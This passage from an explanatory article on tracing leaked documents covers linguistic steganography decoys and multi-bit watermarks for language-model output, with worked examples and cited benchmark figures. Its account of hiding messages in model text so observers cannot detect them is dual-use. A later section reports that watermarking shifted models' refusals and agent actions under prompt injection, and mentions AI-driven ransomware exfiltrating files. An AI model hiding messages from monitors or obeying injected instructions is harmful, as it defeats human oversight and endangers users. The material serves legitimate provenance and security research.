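The identifier can also go into the words, so the text contains only ordinary letters and spaces. In linguistic steganography, a language model writes a new text, and the payload, here the identifier, determines which words it uses. The firm could have a model write a fake memo about office closures and put it in a folder that nobody has a reason to open. If the text later turns up on a forum or in an upload to an AI service, the firm knows someone has been in that folder.

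Raz and colleagues generate their decoys by running arithmetic coding in reverse. Arithmetic coding is a compression method that uses the probabilities of words to turn a text into as few bits as possible, so running it in reverse turns bits into a text.

### Three words of a fake memo

The encoder treats the payload as a number between 0 and 1. With "0." in front, the ten bits of serial number 417 (0110100001) become a binary fraction equal to 417/1,024, or about 0.4072.

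The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each word and as wide as that word's probability. The encoder writes the word whose slice contains 0.4072, then divides that slice the same way among the candidates for the following word. The table uses invented probabilities and only three candidates per step.

| Text so far | Candidates and their slices | Word written |
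|---|---|---|
| (none) | The (50%): 0–0.5; Staff (30%): 0.5–0.8; We (20%): 0.8–1 | The |
| The | lease (40%): 0–0.2; team (30%): 0.2–0.35; landlord (30%): 0.35–0.5 | landlord |
| The landlord | agreed (30%): 0.35–0.395; refused (20%): 0.395–0.425; has (50%): 0.425–0.5 | refused |

The encoder continues until the words determine all ten bits.

To decode the text, the verifier runs the same model and reconstructs the same slices. "The" has the slice from 0 to 0.5, where every number has 0 as its first binary digit. "Landlord" narrows this to 0.35–0.5, where every number begins with 01. "Refused" narrows it to 0.395–0.425, where every number begins with 0110, so the verifier has the first four bits after three words. Copy 418 would start with the same three words, because 418/1,024 is about 0.4082, which is also between 0.395 and 0.425.

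A word with a probability of 50% encodes one bit, and a rarer word encodes more. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, the number almost always falls into that word's slice, so the encoder writes that word and encodes almost no bits. The average number of bits per word is the entropy.

Ordinary text generation uses a random number to select each word. This method uses the payload's bits instead. If those bits look random, as those of an HMAC tag do, each word appears about as often as it normally would.

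### Fooling readers and fooling software

In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) combined arithmetic coding with the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the output departed from the model's normal behaviour. With the full vocabulary and unchanged probabilities, the divergence was only 4 × 10^-8.

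People were harder to fool. Crowd workers read the first three sentences of a news article and judged whether a further sentence was a likely continuation. The generated sentences did as well as real ones only when they carried about one bit per word. To reach that level, Ziegler and colleagues had to make the model favour likely words more than it normally does, which software can detect. The text matched the model's normal output most closely at about four bits per word, but at that rate it did not fool people.

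This greatly affects how long the firm's decoy must be. At one bit per word, the 144-bit payload with the tag needs 144 words and the 560-bit payload with the signature needs 560. At four bits per word, they need 36 and 140 words.

Encoders usually consider only the most likely tokens, because very rare ones make the text read oddly and slow the program down. Ziegler and colleagues used a list of 300 tokens at every step in most of their tests. Shen, Ji and Han (2020), in *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding*, vary the length of the list. At each step, their program uses the shortest list of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 2^-δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. With δ = 0.01, the list covers at least 99.3% of the probability.

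In one example, the program needed ten tokens after "Following the retreat", where "of" is the obvious next word, but 1,059 after "Following the retreat of the". On news text, the method hid 4.8 bits per word, compared with 4.4 for a fixed list of 900 tokens, and stayed closer to the model's own probabilities. Raz and colleagues use this method.

### What "provably secure" means

In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) consider plain arithmetic coding insecure because the same payload bits influence several words in a row. This can leave a bias that someone with access to the model could eventually detect.

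The Meteor method requires a secret key that the sender and verifier share. Both use it to generate the same stream of random-looking bits. For each word, the program combines the next payload bits with fresh bits from this stream using XOR (⊕), then uses the resulting number to select the word.

If the chosen word's slice runs from 0.3 to 0.5, every number in it begins with 01. The verifier learns these two bits and can reverse the ⊕ operation to get two bits of the payload. If the slice runs from 0.4 to 0.6, some of its numbers begin with 0 and others with 1. The verifier then learns nothing, and the program tries the same payload bits again at the next word with fresh random bits. This reduces capacity. With GPT-2, Kaptchuk and colleagues hid 3.09 bits per token, compared with 4.82 for plain arithmetic coding.

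In *Discop*, Ding, Chen and colleagues hide bits in the order of the slices. Suppose the next word is "agreed" (30%), "refused" (20%) or "has" (50%). One arrangement puts them in that order, so "refused" has the slice from 0.3 to 0.5. A second arrangement shifts everything by half, so "has" takes the slice from 0 to 0.5. The sender and verifier both compute the same random number from their key, say 0.35. The sender then writes "refused", using the first arrangement, to hide a 0, or "has", using the second, to hide a 1. With the same random number, the verifier can tell which arrangement produced the word and recover the bit.

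Each word has the same probability in both arrangements, so hiding a message doesn't change how often any word appears. Ding and colleagues extended this to larger vocabularies by repeatedly splitting the candidates into two groups. With GPT-2, their method used 92–95% of the available entropy with zero KL divergence. Meteor's KL divergence was not zero in their tests, which they attribute mainly to how its code rounds probabilities.

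A proof of security for such a scheme shows only that an observer who knows the method and has the same model, but not the key, cannot distinguish text containing a hidden message from the model's ordinary output noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that nobody can distinguish the key's stream of bits from truly random ones.

Kaptchuk and colleagues stress that the guarantee concerns honest model output, not real human communication. A decoy from GPT-2 can be indistinguishable from other GPT-2 output and still stand out in a folder of documents written by people or newer models. The proof also does not guarantee that the payload will survive editing.

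### A generator without a secret key

Raz and colleagues don't use either of these schemes and, as with their character marks, don't claim that the decoys would pass a targeted statistical test. The tag inside the payload depends on the organisation's key, but the process that turns the payload into words depends only on the model and some settings, including the context (an opening text that the model continues).

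The payload begins with the length field, which is 16 in every decoy with a tag. The first 16 bits are therefore always the same, so decoys that the firm generates from the same context should all begin with the same few words. A thief who compares files might notice this.

A thief who knows or guesses the settings could also decode every stolen file and look for the number 16 at the start. That number would appear there by chance in only about one unmarked text in 65,536, so the thief could pick out the decoys without a key. A firm could reduce both risks by leaving out the length field, since tags always have the same length. The remaining bits would look random to anyone without the list of valid tags.

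### How long the decoys are and how long they take

Raz and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and hid about 2.5–5 bits per token. They generated and decoded 100 texts with each type of payload.

| | HMAC tag | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 144 bits | 560 bits |
| Tokens needed for the payload | 29–58 | 112–224 |
| Length of the decoy | About 1.2 KB (200 words) | About 2 KB (330 words) |
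| Average time to generate | 1.2 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Average time to decode | 0.17 seconds | 0.51 seconds |
| Successfully decoded | 99% | 82% |

The identifier takes up only about the first 20 to 45 words. The rest is padding, which leaves room for a firm to add character marks on top of the generated text. Decoding is faster partly because the program can stop as soon as it has recovered the whole identifier.

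Raz and colleagues suggest 1,000 to 5,000 decoys for an organisation with 100,000 files. Generating 5,000 decoys with signatures would take about five hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

### Why decoding fails

The decoder needs exactly the same model, tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), context and settings as the encoder. If it uses a different slice at any point, every later slice is also wrong, so the rest of the payload becomes nonsense.

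According to Raz and colleagues, unusual characters cause the failures in the table. Before the decoder reads the words, a clean-up program removes character marks, for example by changing Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters. Occasionally GPT-2 itself writes an unusual character in the decoy. The clean-up then changes the generated text, and the decoder can no longer track its position in it. Raz and colleagues had already blocked tokens that the clean-up would alter, but some characters evidently got through. GPT-2 can build a single character out of several tokens, which a check of individual tokens might miss.

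If 1% of texts with 144 bits fail, we would expect about 4% to fail with 560 bits because of the greater length alone, but 18% did. Some of the gap may be luck, since a test with 100 texts can't distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 4% or 5%. There may also be another cause.

The verifier may fail to recover the identifier because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "week" and then "end" as separate tokens. The verifier receives only the text, and the tokeniser reads "weekend" as a single token. The probability in this example is only 2 in 100,000, but a decoy contains many places where something similar can happen. Jiang cites Yan and Murawaki's finding that models with seven billion parameters lose 5–10%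 of 128-bit messages this way. At the same rate per bit, 20–37% of signed payloads would fail. A larger model with a cleaner vocabulary would not solve this problem.

The simplest remedy is to block any token that could cause ambiguity, but this changes the model's probabilities. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) explains that a scheme is perfectly secure only if hiding the bits and removing the ambiguity both leave those probabilities unchanged.

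An earlier method, SyncPool, does this by grouping tokens that begin the same way and using the payload to choose only the group. Nearly every English word token begins with a single space, so with a large vocabulary most words end up in the same group. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, Jiang found that this left only 14.2% of the entropy for the payload.

In Jiang's own scheme, the shared key determines whether a token such as "week" ends there or continues, and the payload determines everything else. This loses 7–9% of the entropy. In its main test, the scheme decoded all 1,800 English, Chinese and Japanese texts.

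*STEAD* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which fills in words throughout a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The scheme tolerates a limited number of changed, added or missing tokens, so it can handle most tokenisation errors and some deliberate tampering. Methods that only remove ambiguity can't handle such tampering.

For decoys, though, there is a much easier solution. The firm makes them in advance, so it can decode each one immediately and throw away those that fail. To replace a failed decoy, it can change the file's label slightly and run the generator again. The new label gives a new payload, which is needed because the same payload and context always produce the same text. With an 18% failure rate, a usable signed decoy would take about five seconds on average, including the check.

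This check only shows that the firm's own computer can decode the text. Raz and colleagues ran the encoder and decoder on one workstation, but an AI vendor would probably have different hardware. Small rounding differences between machines can shift the edge of a slice and, in rare cases, change which word's slice the number falls into. Jiang runs the critical calculation on an ordinary processor in a fixed order so that the encoder and decoder get the same result.

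Software updates can also cause problems. Raz and colleagues had to write extra code to keep their generator working with newer versions of a widely used library. A verifier would have to keep the old model and its settings for as long as the decoys circulated.

### Why this only makes bait

The payload determines the words, so the firm can't decide what the text says. In the example above, the landlord refused because the third slice happened to contain 0.4072. With a different identifier, the landlord might have agreed. A real memo has to give the correct offices and dates, so the firm can't generate it this way. The firm also can't correct a wrong date in the part of a finished decoy that carries the payload, because the decoder couldn't correctly read the payload after that point.

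The firm has some influence over the decoy's subject. Ding and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the sender writes the opening and the verifier treats an agreed number of the first tokens as the context. The decoy could begin with a genuine paragraph about the Leeds office, and the model would continue from there. Varying the opening would also prevent decoys from all starting with the same words.

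It is doubtful that the result would convince anyone. Shen and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a sentence was grammatical, free of factual errors, and a likely continuation of a news article. They accepted 51% of the generated sentences and 67% of the real ones, and rejected the generated ones mostly because of factual errors. One sample text about George Washington included the claim that "the navy introduced Continental forces to Britain".

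Those workers judged single sentences about events that most of them knew only from the news. A 200-word decoy contains about ten sentences, and an employee reading it may know which offices the firm has. Raz and colleagues also used a smaller GPT-2 than Shen and colleagues did, and they did not test whether people believed their decoys.

A less convincing decoy may be enough to fool an automated thief. In an experiment by Raz and colleagues, AI-driven ransomware chose ten of 288 files by their names and sent the contents to a language model for analysis. The decoys had names such as "Dropbox_API_Token.txt". The text reached the filter before any model could judge whether it made sense. So this kind of decoy seems better suited to catching someone who steals files in bulk than someone who reads a memo and decides to post it.

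### A stronger model and its cost to the verifier

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and current models write far better. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) tests its method and seven others, including versions of Meteor and Discop, on models that follow instructions. The firm could ask such a model for a memo about closing the Leeds office. It could also generate ten versions with slightly different labels and have someone choose the most believable one.

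These models often concentrate more probability on a single next token, so each token might carry fewer bits. Even at one bit per token, the payload with the tag would fit into about 110 words and the payload with the signature into about 420, both still shorter than the real memo.

The verifier would do most of the computing. A vendor that checked a million uploads a day with GPT-2, at 0.17 seconds each, would need about 48 hours of GPU time, or two GPUs running constantly. A model with eight billion parameters is about 65 times as large, so if decoding time rose in proportion, each check would take 11 seconds and the vendor would need around 130 GPUs. By contrast, decoding character marks takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

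The vendor could reduce this considerably. It already has the whole text, so it could calculate the probabilities for all positions in one pass instead of one token at a time. If the payload has a length field, the vendor could also stop after the first few words whenever the field contains an impossible value, which would rule out nearly all unmarked texts. But the length field would also help a thief find the decoys.

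The time needed to process an upload also depends on whether organisations share a secret context. If 1,000 organisations each chose their own, the vendor might have to run the model 1,000 times for every upload, which would take nearly three minutes per text with GPT-2.

Switching to Meteor or Discop would hide the decoys better, but the vendor would then need each organisation's secret key to read the identifiers. This would give up the main advantage of signatures, which is that outsiders can check them. Anyone given the key for a check could also use it to find the organisation's other decoys.

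With public-key steganography, a firm could use the vendor's public key to write decoys whose hidden identifiers only the vendor can read. Kaptchuk and colleagues tested an older scheme of this type with GPT-2. Hiding 16 bytes, the length of an HMAC tag, took 43 seconds to 13 minutes, depending on the security setting, and produced texts of 2.3 to 13.6 KB.

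## Marking a model's ordinary output with an organisation's identifier

The payload determines what a decoy says, whereas a watermark in ordinary model output only changes how likely the model is to pick each of several words that would fit. The firm can therefore watermark the real office-closures memo and keep the offices and dates correct. But a watermark can hide much less. Park and colleagues marked 500-token texts with 64-bit identifiers, which is about 0.13 bits per token, compared with 2.5–5 in the GPT-2 decoys.

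Capacity is low mainly because the detector has so little information. A verifier knows the opening text of a decoy but may not know the prompt behind a leaked memo, and so can't tell how likely each word in the memo was. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) add in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* that a detector for text from the whole internet should not need access to the model.

### How a key leaves a pattern in word choices

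Many watermarks build on a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model writes a token, a program hashes the secret key together with one or more preceding tokens. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, here of equal size. It then multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ, where δ sets the strength of the watermark, and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one.

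Suppose the memo so far reads "The Leeds office will", and the model gives "close" and "shut" a probability of 50% each. If only "close" is green and δ is 2, the probability of "close" rises to 88%, since e² is about 7.4 and 7.4 / 8.4 = 0.88. The split between green and red words depends on the preceding word, so "close" may be red elsewhere.

The detector repeats the splits and counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, about half the tokens are green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

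z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary, here 0.5. It measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the chance level.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a 55-word paragraph in which eight words have good substitutes. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight match the key, compared with four in the unmarked version. Counting only those eight words, z is (7 − 4) / √2, or 2.1. An unmarked paragraph would have seven or more matches about 3.5% of the time, so seven matches are weak evidence of a watermark.

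However, the detector can't identify the eight replaceable words, so it has to count every word. If the 600-word memo had the same proportion of replaceable words, about 87 would be more likely to be green, and the other 513 would be green or red at random. With each word as one token, the memo would have about 333 green words instead of the expected 300, giving a z of 2.7. About one in 250 unmarked memos would score that high.

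Real watermarks usually do better because many other words also have alternatives. Park and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts would be wrongly flagged as marked. At that threshold, the green-list method with δ = 2 detected 93% of marked 50-token texts and 99% of marked 200-token texts.

### Keeping the average unchanged

Green lists change how often a model uses each word. If a model would normally choose one word 1% of the time and its only alternative 99% of the time, setting δ = 2 would raise the rarer word to about 2.3%, averaged over all possible splits. Across a whole memo, this makes odd words more common.

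SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, avoids this by holding a tournament between candidate words. The program uses the key and the preceding words to score each candidate 0 or 1. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

Suppose the text so far is "The landlord" and the candidates for the next word are "agreed" (30%), "refused" (20%) and "has" (50%). If only "agreed" scores 1, it wins whenever the program draws it at least once in two draws, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If "agreed" scores 0 and the other two score 1, it wins only when the program draws it twice, so its probability falls to 9%. Averaged over every combination of scores, its probability is still exactly 30%.

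In general, the new probability of a word is

p × (1 + g − ḡ),

where p is the old probability, g is the word's score, and ḡ is the average score of all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. SynthID-Text repeats this in several rounds with fresh scores. The detector checks whether the words in the text have more high scores than chance would produce, so each token supplies several pieces of evidence.

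The average stays the same only if the program doesn't reuse its random scores. If the same preceding words occurred again, they would produce the same scores, and the watermark would push towards the same choice each time. Park and colleagues' program therefore leaves such places unmarked. When it used the two preceding tokens, 86.6% of the text carried the mark, compared with 97.2% when it used four. A memo that keeps repeating "the Leeds office" would have more unmarked places than most texts.

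### One key for each customer

A presence watermark shows only whether a text was marked with a particular key. To identify customers, an AI vendor could give each business customer its own key. The vendor would then run the detector on a leaked text with every key and identify the customer whose key gave the highest score. Similarly, a firm that ran its own model could generate each of the 1,000 memos with a different key.

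This approach doesn't require a new kind of watermark, and it is accurate. Gloaguen and colleagues compared Cycle-Shift, a version by Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues that treats every possible payload as a separate key, with other methods that leave the average distribution unchanged. On texts of 250–350 tokens, Cycle-Shift recovered 77.8% of 16-bit payloads, while the next best method, ArcMark, recovered 41.7%.

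The drawback is that the detector has to test every possible identifier. It needs 1,000 tests for 1,000 customers, but a 32-bit payload has 4.3 billion possible values. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that extracting a 32-bit message took about eight hours with one method of this type and about 2.3 hours with another. Cycle-Shift takes only about eight milliseconds per text at 16 bits, because it uses a single list of scores and shifts it by a different number of places for each payload. But the number of shifts can't exceed the size of the vocabulary, which limits the payload to about 17 bits with Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the test. More keys also make it more likely that a wrong one scores high by chance, so the detector needs a stricter threshold.

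Vendors do not necessarily want to mark output with a customer's identifier. According to claudefa.st, Anthropic uses one key for all of Claude's output, so the key cannot identify which customer generated a text.

### One key, with each word assigned to one bit

Multi-bit watermarks use a single key and hide the identifier as a payload. Many are based on Yoo, Ahn and Kwak's 2024 method. It uses position allocation, in which the preceding text determines which part of the payload the next token carries.

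In its simplest form, each token carries one bit. Recipient 417 has the payload 0110100001. If the hash of the key and the word "will" selects the third bit, which is 1, the program makes green words more likely to come next. If the bit were 0, it would favour red words. The detector doesn't need the payload to compute the same hash and find that the word after "will" belongs to the third bit. It counts a green word there as a vote for 1 and a red word as a vote for 0, then takes the majority for each bit across the whole text.

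Some bits get more votes than others because some words are much more common. Qu and colleagues found that "the" made up 3.4% of all tokens in a collection of web text. In a 32-bit payload, an even split would give each bit about 3.1% of the votes, so the bit assigned to "the" gets at least that share from the tokens that follow "the", plus votes from tokens that follow other words assigned to it. In their example with 16 bits and 200 tokens, one bit gets 23 votes and another only three.

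If each vote is right 70% of the time, the majority of three votes is right about 78% of the time, and the majority of 23 votes about 98%.

### Segments and error correction

Qu and colleagues even out the votes by assigning each token to a segment of several bits. With two bits per segment, recipient 417's payload becomes 01, 10, 10, 00, 01, or 1, 2, 2, 0, 1. If the word "will" selects the third segment, the program hashes the key, the word "will" and that segment's value, 2, to make the green list. To read the segment, the detector tries the values 0 to 3 and keeps the one that produces the most green words. In the 16-bit example, packing the bits into four segments gives each one between 48 and 56 of the 200 tokens.

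This also shortens the search, because the detector can try the values of each segment separately. For 32 bits in four segments, it tries 4 × 256 = 1,024 values. Qu and colleagues' program took 0.6 seconds.

They also add an error-correcting code, the Reed–Solomon code. Four segments can be treated as four points, which determine one curve of the third degree. The program calculates two further points on the curve and hides all six. Two different curves of this kind can share at most three points, so if one of the six points is wrong, only the correct curve passes through the other five. The detector can therefore repair one wrong segment, however many of its bits are wrong. (The real code does this with whole numbers in a finite number system.)

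For 20-bit messages in 200-token texts, Qu and colleagues recovered 97.6% in full, compared with 49.2% for Yoo, Ahn and Kwak's method.

### Payloads that leave the average unchanged

Qu and colleagues' method still uses green lists, so a stronger watermark makes the wording less natural. StealthInk, published in 2025, combines position allocation with an unbiased way of choosing words. As Park and colleagues describe it, the program shuffles the vocabulary and lays the words' probabilities along a line. It then removes all the probability from one stretch of the line and doubles it in a matching stretch. Over many random shuffles, each word gains as much probability as it loses.

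BiMark, from the same year, works in ten rounds. Each round splits the vocabulary in two, raises the probabilities of one half, and lowers those of the other. The program XORs the payload bit with a random bit from the key to decide which half to raise. Each half is equally likely to be raised whatever the payload is, so the probabilities stay the same on average. The detector can recompute the random bit and reverse the XOR to recover the payload bit.

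In BiMark, all ten rounds for a given token carry the same payload bit. Park and colleagues start from this method and make three changes to create WeaveMark:

1. They give different rounds to different bits, so each token carries several bits and each bit gets evidence from more places in the text.
2. They shuffle the rounds. Later rounds partly blur earlier ones, and the detector read the first round correctly 72% of the time but the tenth only 57%. Without shuffling, some bits always get the least reliable rounds.
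3. They add an error-correcting code that doubles the number of bits. Its decoder considers how clear each vote was, so 100 votes to 0 counts for much more than 100 to 99.

In the main test, with 32-bit identifiers in 200-token texts, BiMark recovered 20.8% of the identifiers in full. The first change raised this to 24.0%, adding shuffling raised it to 55.9%, and then adding the code raised it to 89.8%. The code accounts for most of the improvement, since BiMark with only the code added reached 80.6%.

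Adding the code lowered bit accuracy from 96.7% to 90.5%, because the same words had to carry twice as many bits, but it raised the recovery rate by 34 percentage points. A firm comparing products by bit accuracy would therefore have chosen the one with the lower recovery rate.

### Every bit at every token

Gloaguen and colleagues do not use position allocation. Their program uses the key and the preceding words to compute a random string of zeros and ones for each candidate word. Each string is the same length as the payload, and the program favours words whose strings match the payload in many places.

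For recipient 417, the comparison might look like this:

| | String | Places that agree with the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0110100001 | |
| "close" | 0110110011 | 8 of 10 |
| "shut" | 1100010101 | 5 of 10 |

The program therefore makes "close" more likely than "shut". The detector computes the string for each word in the text and takes the most common bit at each place in the strings. In an 800-token memo, each of the ten bits gets 800 votes. Each vote is weaker than with position allocation, because a single word's string rarely matches the whole payload.

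They also have a version that counts the votes for each bit while the model writes. Suppose one bit is already 20 votes ahead, another is one vote behind, and 100 tokens will follow the next word. If the rest of the text were unmarked, a correct vote now instead of a wrong one would raise the first bit's chance of ending up correct by about one percentage point and the second's by about eight. The program therefore gives much more weight to the second bit. The length of the text isn't known in advance, so the program averages this calculation over several lengths. This version uses the same detector.

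Marking slows generation. On one GPU, Llama-3.1-8B generated 3,822 tokens a second without a watermark and 356 with this counting version. Writing 1,000 copies of the memo, about 800,000 tokens, would take 37 minutes instead of three and a half. A faster variant with similar results would need about ten minutes.

### How much unedited text can carry

The table shows recovery rates for unedited text. The first two columns come from Park and colleagues' wider comparison, and the last two from Gloaguen and colleagues' test of methods that leave the average unchanged. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely words.

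| Method | 16 bits, 200 tokens, temperature 1 | 32 bits, 200 tokens, temperature 1 | 16 bits, 250–350 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 32 bits, 250–350 tokens, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveMark | 99.0% | 89.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| BiMark | 77.5% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| Segments with Reed–Solomon code | 73.9% | 17.1% | Not included | Not included |
| Position allocation with green lists | 66.1% | 7.3% | Not included | Not included |
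| StealthInk | 31.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Cycle-Shift | Not tested | Not tested | 77.8% | Not possible |
| Every bit at every token, with SynthID-Text | Not tested | Not tested | 15.8% | 0.3% |

BiMark did far worse in Gloaguen and colleagues' test, even though the texts were longer. The temperature probably explains much of this. MC²Mark, another method that leaves the average unchanged, recovered no 32-bit payloads at a temperature of 0.7, but 20.9% of them when Gloaguen and colleagues raised it to 1. A higher temperature gives the model more words to choose between, which leaves more room for a mark. The perplexity of unmarked text, roughly the number of equally likely words the model seems to be choosing between, rose from 3.15 to 4.99.

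Their own method also did much better with more freedom. At a temperature of 1, the counting version recovered 62.9% of 32-bit payloads when they allowed the perplexity to rise to 6. WeaveMark's 89% at 200 tokens is higher, but neither paper tests the other's method, and the models and prompts differed. At a temperature of 0.7, WeaveMark would probably recover less.

Longer texts allow longer identifiers. Park and colleagues' results at about six tokens per bit fit a simple rule:

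| Payload | Length | WeaveMark's recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100 tokens | 92.8% |
| 32 bits | 200 tokens | 89.4% |
| 64 bits | 400 tokens | 78.7% |

WeaveMark encodes the identifier in 16-bit blocks, and every block must be decoded correctly to recover it. If each block is correct 92.8% of the time, two should both be correct 86% of the time and all four 74%, which is close to the measured rates. An identifier twice as long therefore needs slightly more than twice the text for the same recovery rate.

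Short texts have too few votes to determine each bit. At 50 tokens, WeaveMark recovered 76.0% of 16-bit identifiers and BiMark recovered 4.8%. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even a presence watermark may fail if the text is too short.

A longer factual text may not help much either. If the next word is 99% certain and the alternative is green, a watermark with δ = 2 raises the alternative's chance from 1% to only about 7%. Most votes from an address or a list of closing dates are therefore random. If the model always picks the most likely word, SynthID-Text cannot leave a mark, because both candidates in each tournament are the same word.

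Program code is similar. After "for i in range", Python code nearly always continues with an opening bracket. A strong watermark can force an unlikely character, but that may break the program. Without a watermark, Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. At watermark settings that kept this score at 40% or higher, Gloaguen and colleagues' method recovered only 17.3% of 32-bit payloads from ordinary explanatory text, compared with 6.0% for the best earlier method.

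### What this means for the memo

WeaveMark recovered 97.7% of 12-bit identifiers from only 100 tokens, but the predictable wording of an 800-token memo would leave less room for a ten-bit identifier than that result suggests.

If only half of the memo's tokens had as much freedom as those in the tests, the evidence would be half as strong, but the random votes would add as much noise as before. Because noise grows with the square root of the length, the detector would need four times as much text to compensate. The identifier in the 800-token memo would be about as easy to read as one in a 200-token text from the tests. If only a quarter of the tokens had that freedom, the memo would be equivalent to a 50-token text.

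| Share of the memo's tokens with normal freedom | Comparable test length | 16-bit identifier | 32-bit identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 tokens | About 99% | About 89% |
| A quarter | 50 tokens | About 76% | Below 48% |

These rough estimates suggest that the firm should use a short identifier and write explanatory paragraphs, not only lists of dates. They also suggest that a leaker who quotes two paragraphs out of ten may leave too little text to recover the identifier. If half of those 160 tokens had normal freedom, they would correspond to only 40.

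All these figures are for unedited text. Gloaguen and colleagues found that changing 10% of the words reduced recovery of 32-bit payloads to almost zero.

A memo marked with a single identifier for the organisation has only one version to proofread, whereas if each of 1,000 recipients gets a separate version, somebody has to proofread all 1,000 or accept that some may contain mistakes.

An AI vendor may use the payload for its own purposes. Qu and colleagues describe a vendor that puts the user's ID in every answer to trace misuse. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that users may be unable to find out what their text contains or who can decode it, and call for clear disclosure and for payloads with a limited purpose.

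### What a recovery rate leaves out

Bit accuracy and recovery rate apply only to text that contains a payload. Gloaguen and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for measuring only these. In practice most texts are unmarked, and a decoder that takes the majority value for each bit returns an identifier for those too.

A common remedy is to add check bits. A random string passes a check of k bits about once in 2^k times, so 16 check bits let through about one random string in 65,536. But the check bits take up payload, so a watermark that can carry 32 bits would have only 16 left for the identifier. A failed check also doesn't show which bits were wrong.

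WeaveMark can set aside some of its rounds for a presence watermark that does not depend on the payload, so the detector can test for a known pattern. BiMark searches for the best-fitting pattern instead, which inflates the score of unmarked text. To keep false alarms at 1% with 32-bit payloads, BiMark needed a threshold of 5.55 standard deviations and WeaveMark only 2.33. Using two of ten rounds for the presence watermark lowered Park and colleagues' recovery rate for 32-bit identifiers in 200 tokens from 89.8% to 71.2%.

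Some published detectors also understate how often they raise false alarms. Gloaguen and colleagues ran detectors on 1,000 human-written texts of 200 tokens each. The detectors for StealthInk and for Yoo, Ahn and Kwak's method flagged more of these texts than their stated false-alarm rates allowed. Gloaguen and colleagues corrected this by simulating the scores that unmarked text should produce.

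They propose a confidence score for every bit. If a text is unmarked, each vote is like a coin toss. With 300 votes, at least 173 have to agree before the result would be less than 1% likely by chance. Their new metric counts a bit as correct only if the detector read it correctly and it passed this test. For their method with SynthID-Text, this gave a much less flattering result than bit accuracy:

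| Payload | Bit accuracy | Correct and confident bits | Whole payload recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 87.2% | 58.9% | 15.8% |
| 32 bits | 79.3% | 41.3% | 0.3% |
| 64 bits | 71.8% | 27.0% | 0.0% |

The score helps when part of the payload is unreadable. If the detector reads seven of the memo's ten bits with high confidence and all seven are correct, at most eight of the 1,000 recipients remain. The firm could then check those names against its access logs. A decoder that returned only a complete identifier would probably have returned the wrong one.

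However, a single confident bit is weak evidence that a text is marked. Each bit of an unmarked text has up to a 1% chance of passing the test, so the chance that at least one bit of a 32-bit payload passes can be as high as 27%. The counting version recovers more payloads in full by strengthening bits that are behind, but it stops strengthening those that are already ahead, so fewer bits stand out clearly from chance.

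### What the watermark costs in quality

Park and colleagues measured quality by having marked models summarise news articles and translate from English into Romanian. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference, unmarked text scored 30.5 and WeaveMark almost the same. Position allocation with green lists scored 29.8 with δ = 2 and 26.5 with δ = 3. On BLEU, which counts exact matches of word sequences in translations, the score fell from 25.2 for unmarked text to 23.2 with WeaveMark and 16.8 with the stronger green lists. Even a watermark that leaves the average unchanged may therefore reduce quality somewhat.

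Google DeepMind introduced SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It compared nearly 20 million responses from its chatbot Gemini and reported that users rated watermarked and ordinary responses no differently. Anthropic, which has based its own watermark on SynthID-Text, also says the method has no practical impact on quality or content.

Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI, tested SynthID-Text on six models in *The Provenance Tax* (2026), using the configuration that leaves the average unchanged. It compared runs with and without the watermark and counted how often two outcomes changed: whether models refused harmful requests, and whether AI agents, which act by calling other programs, made the right calls. Both changed, by amounts that depended on the model and the key. On some models, the watermark changed more outcomes than a change of temperature did.

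The changes were largest for some models under prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into the text a model processes. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that, in the study, the share of changed outcomes for Gemma-3-27b rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under such attacks. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

Google's result and Lasso Security's are compatible. A watermark can make some answers better and others worse, and Lasso Security notes that opposite changes can cancel out in overall scores. The guarantee also concerns an average over many random keys, but a firm uses one key, and an agent may act on a single choice of words. Replacing "close" with "shut" hardly matters in a memo, but if a watermark changes an agent's choice from "archive" to "delete", the firm could lose a file. A firm should test its agents with its own key before marking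 everything its models produce, or leave the watermark off for commands.

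## Giving each recipient different wording or facts, and what happens when they compare copies

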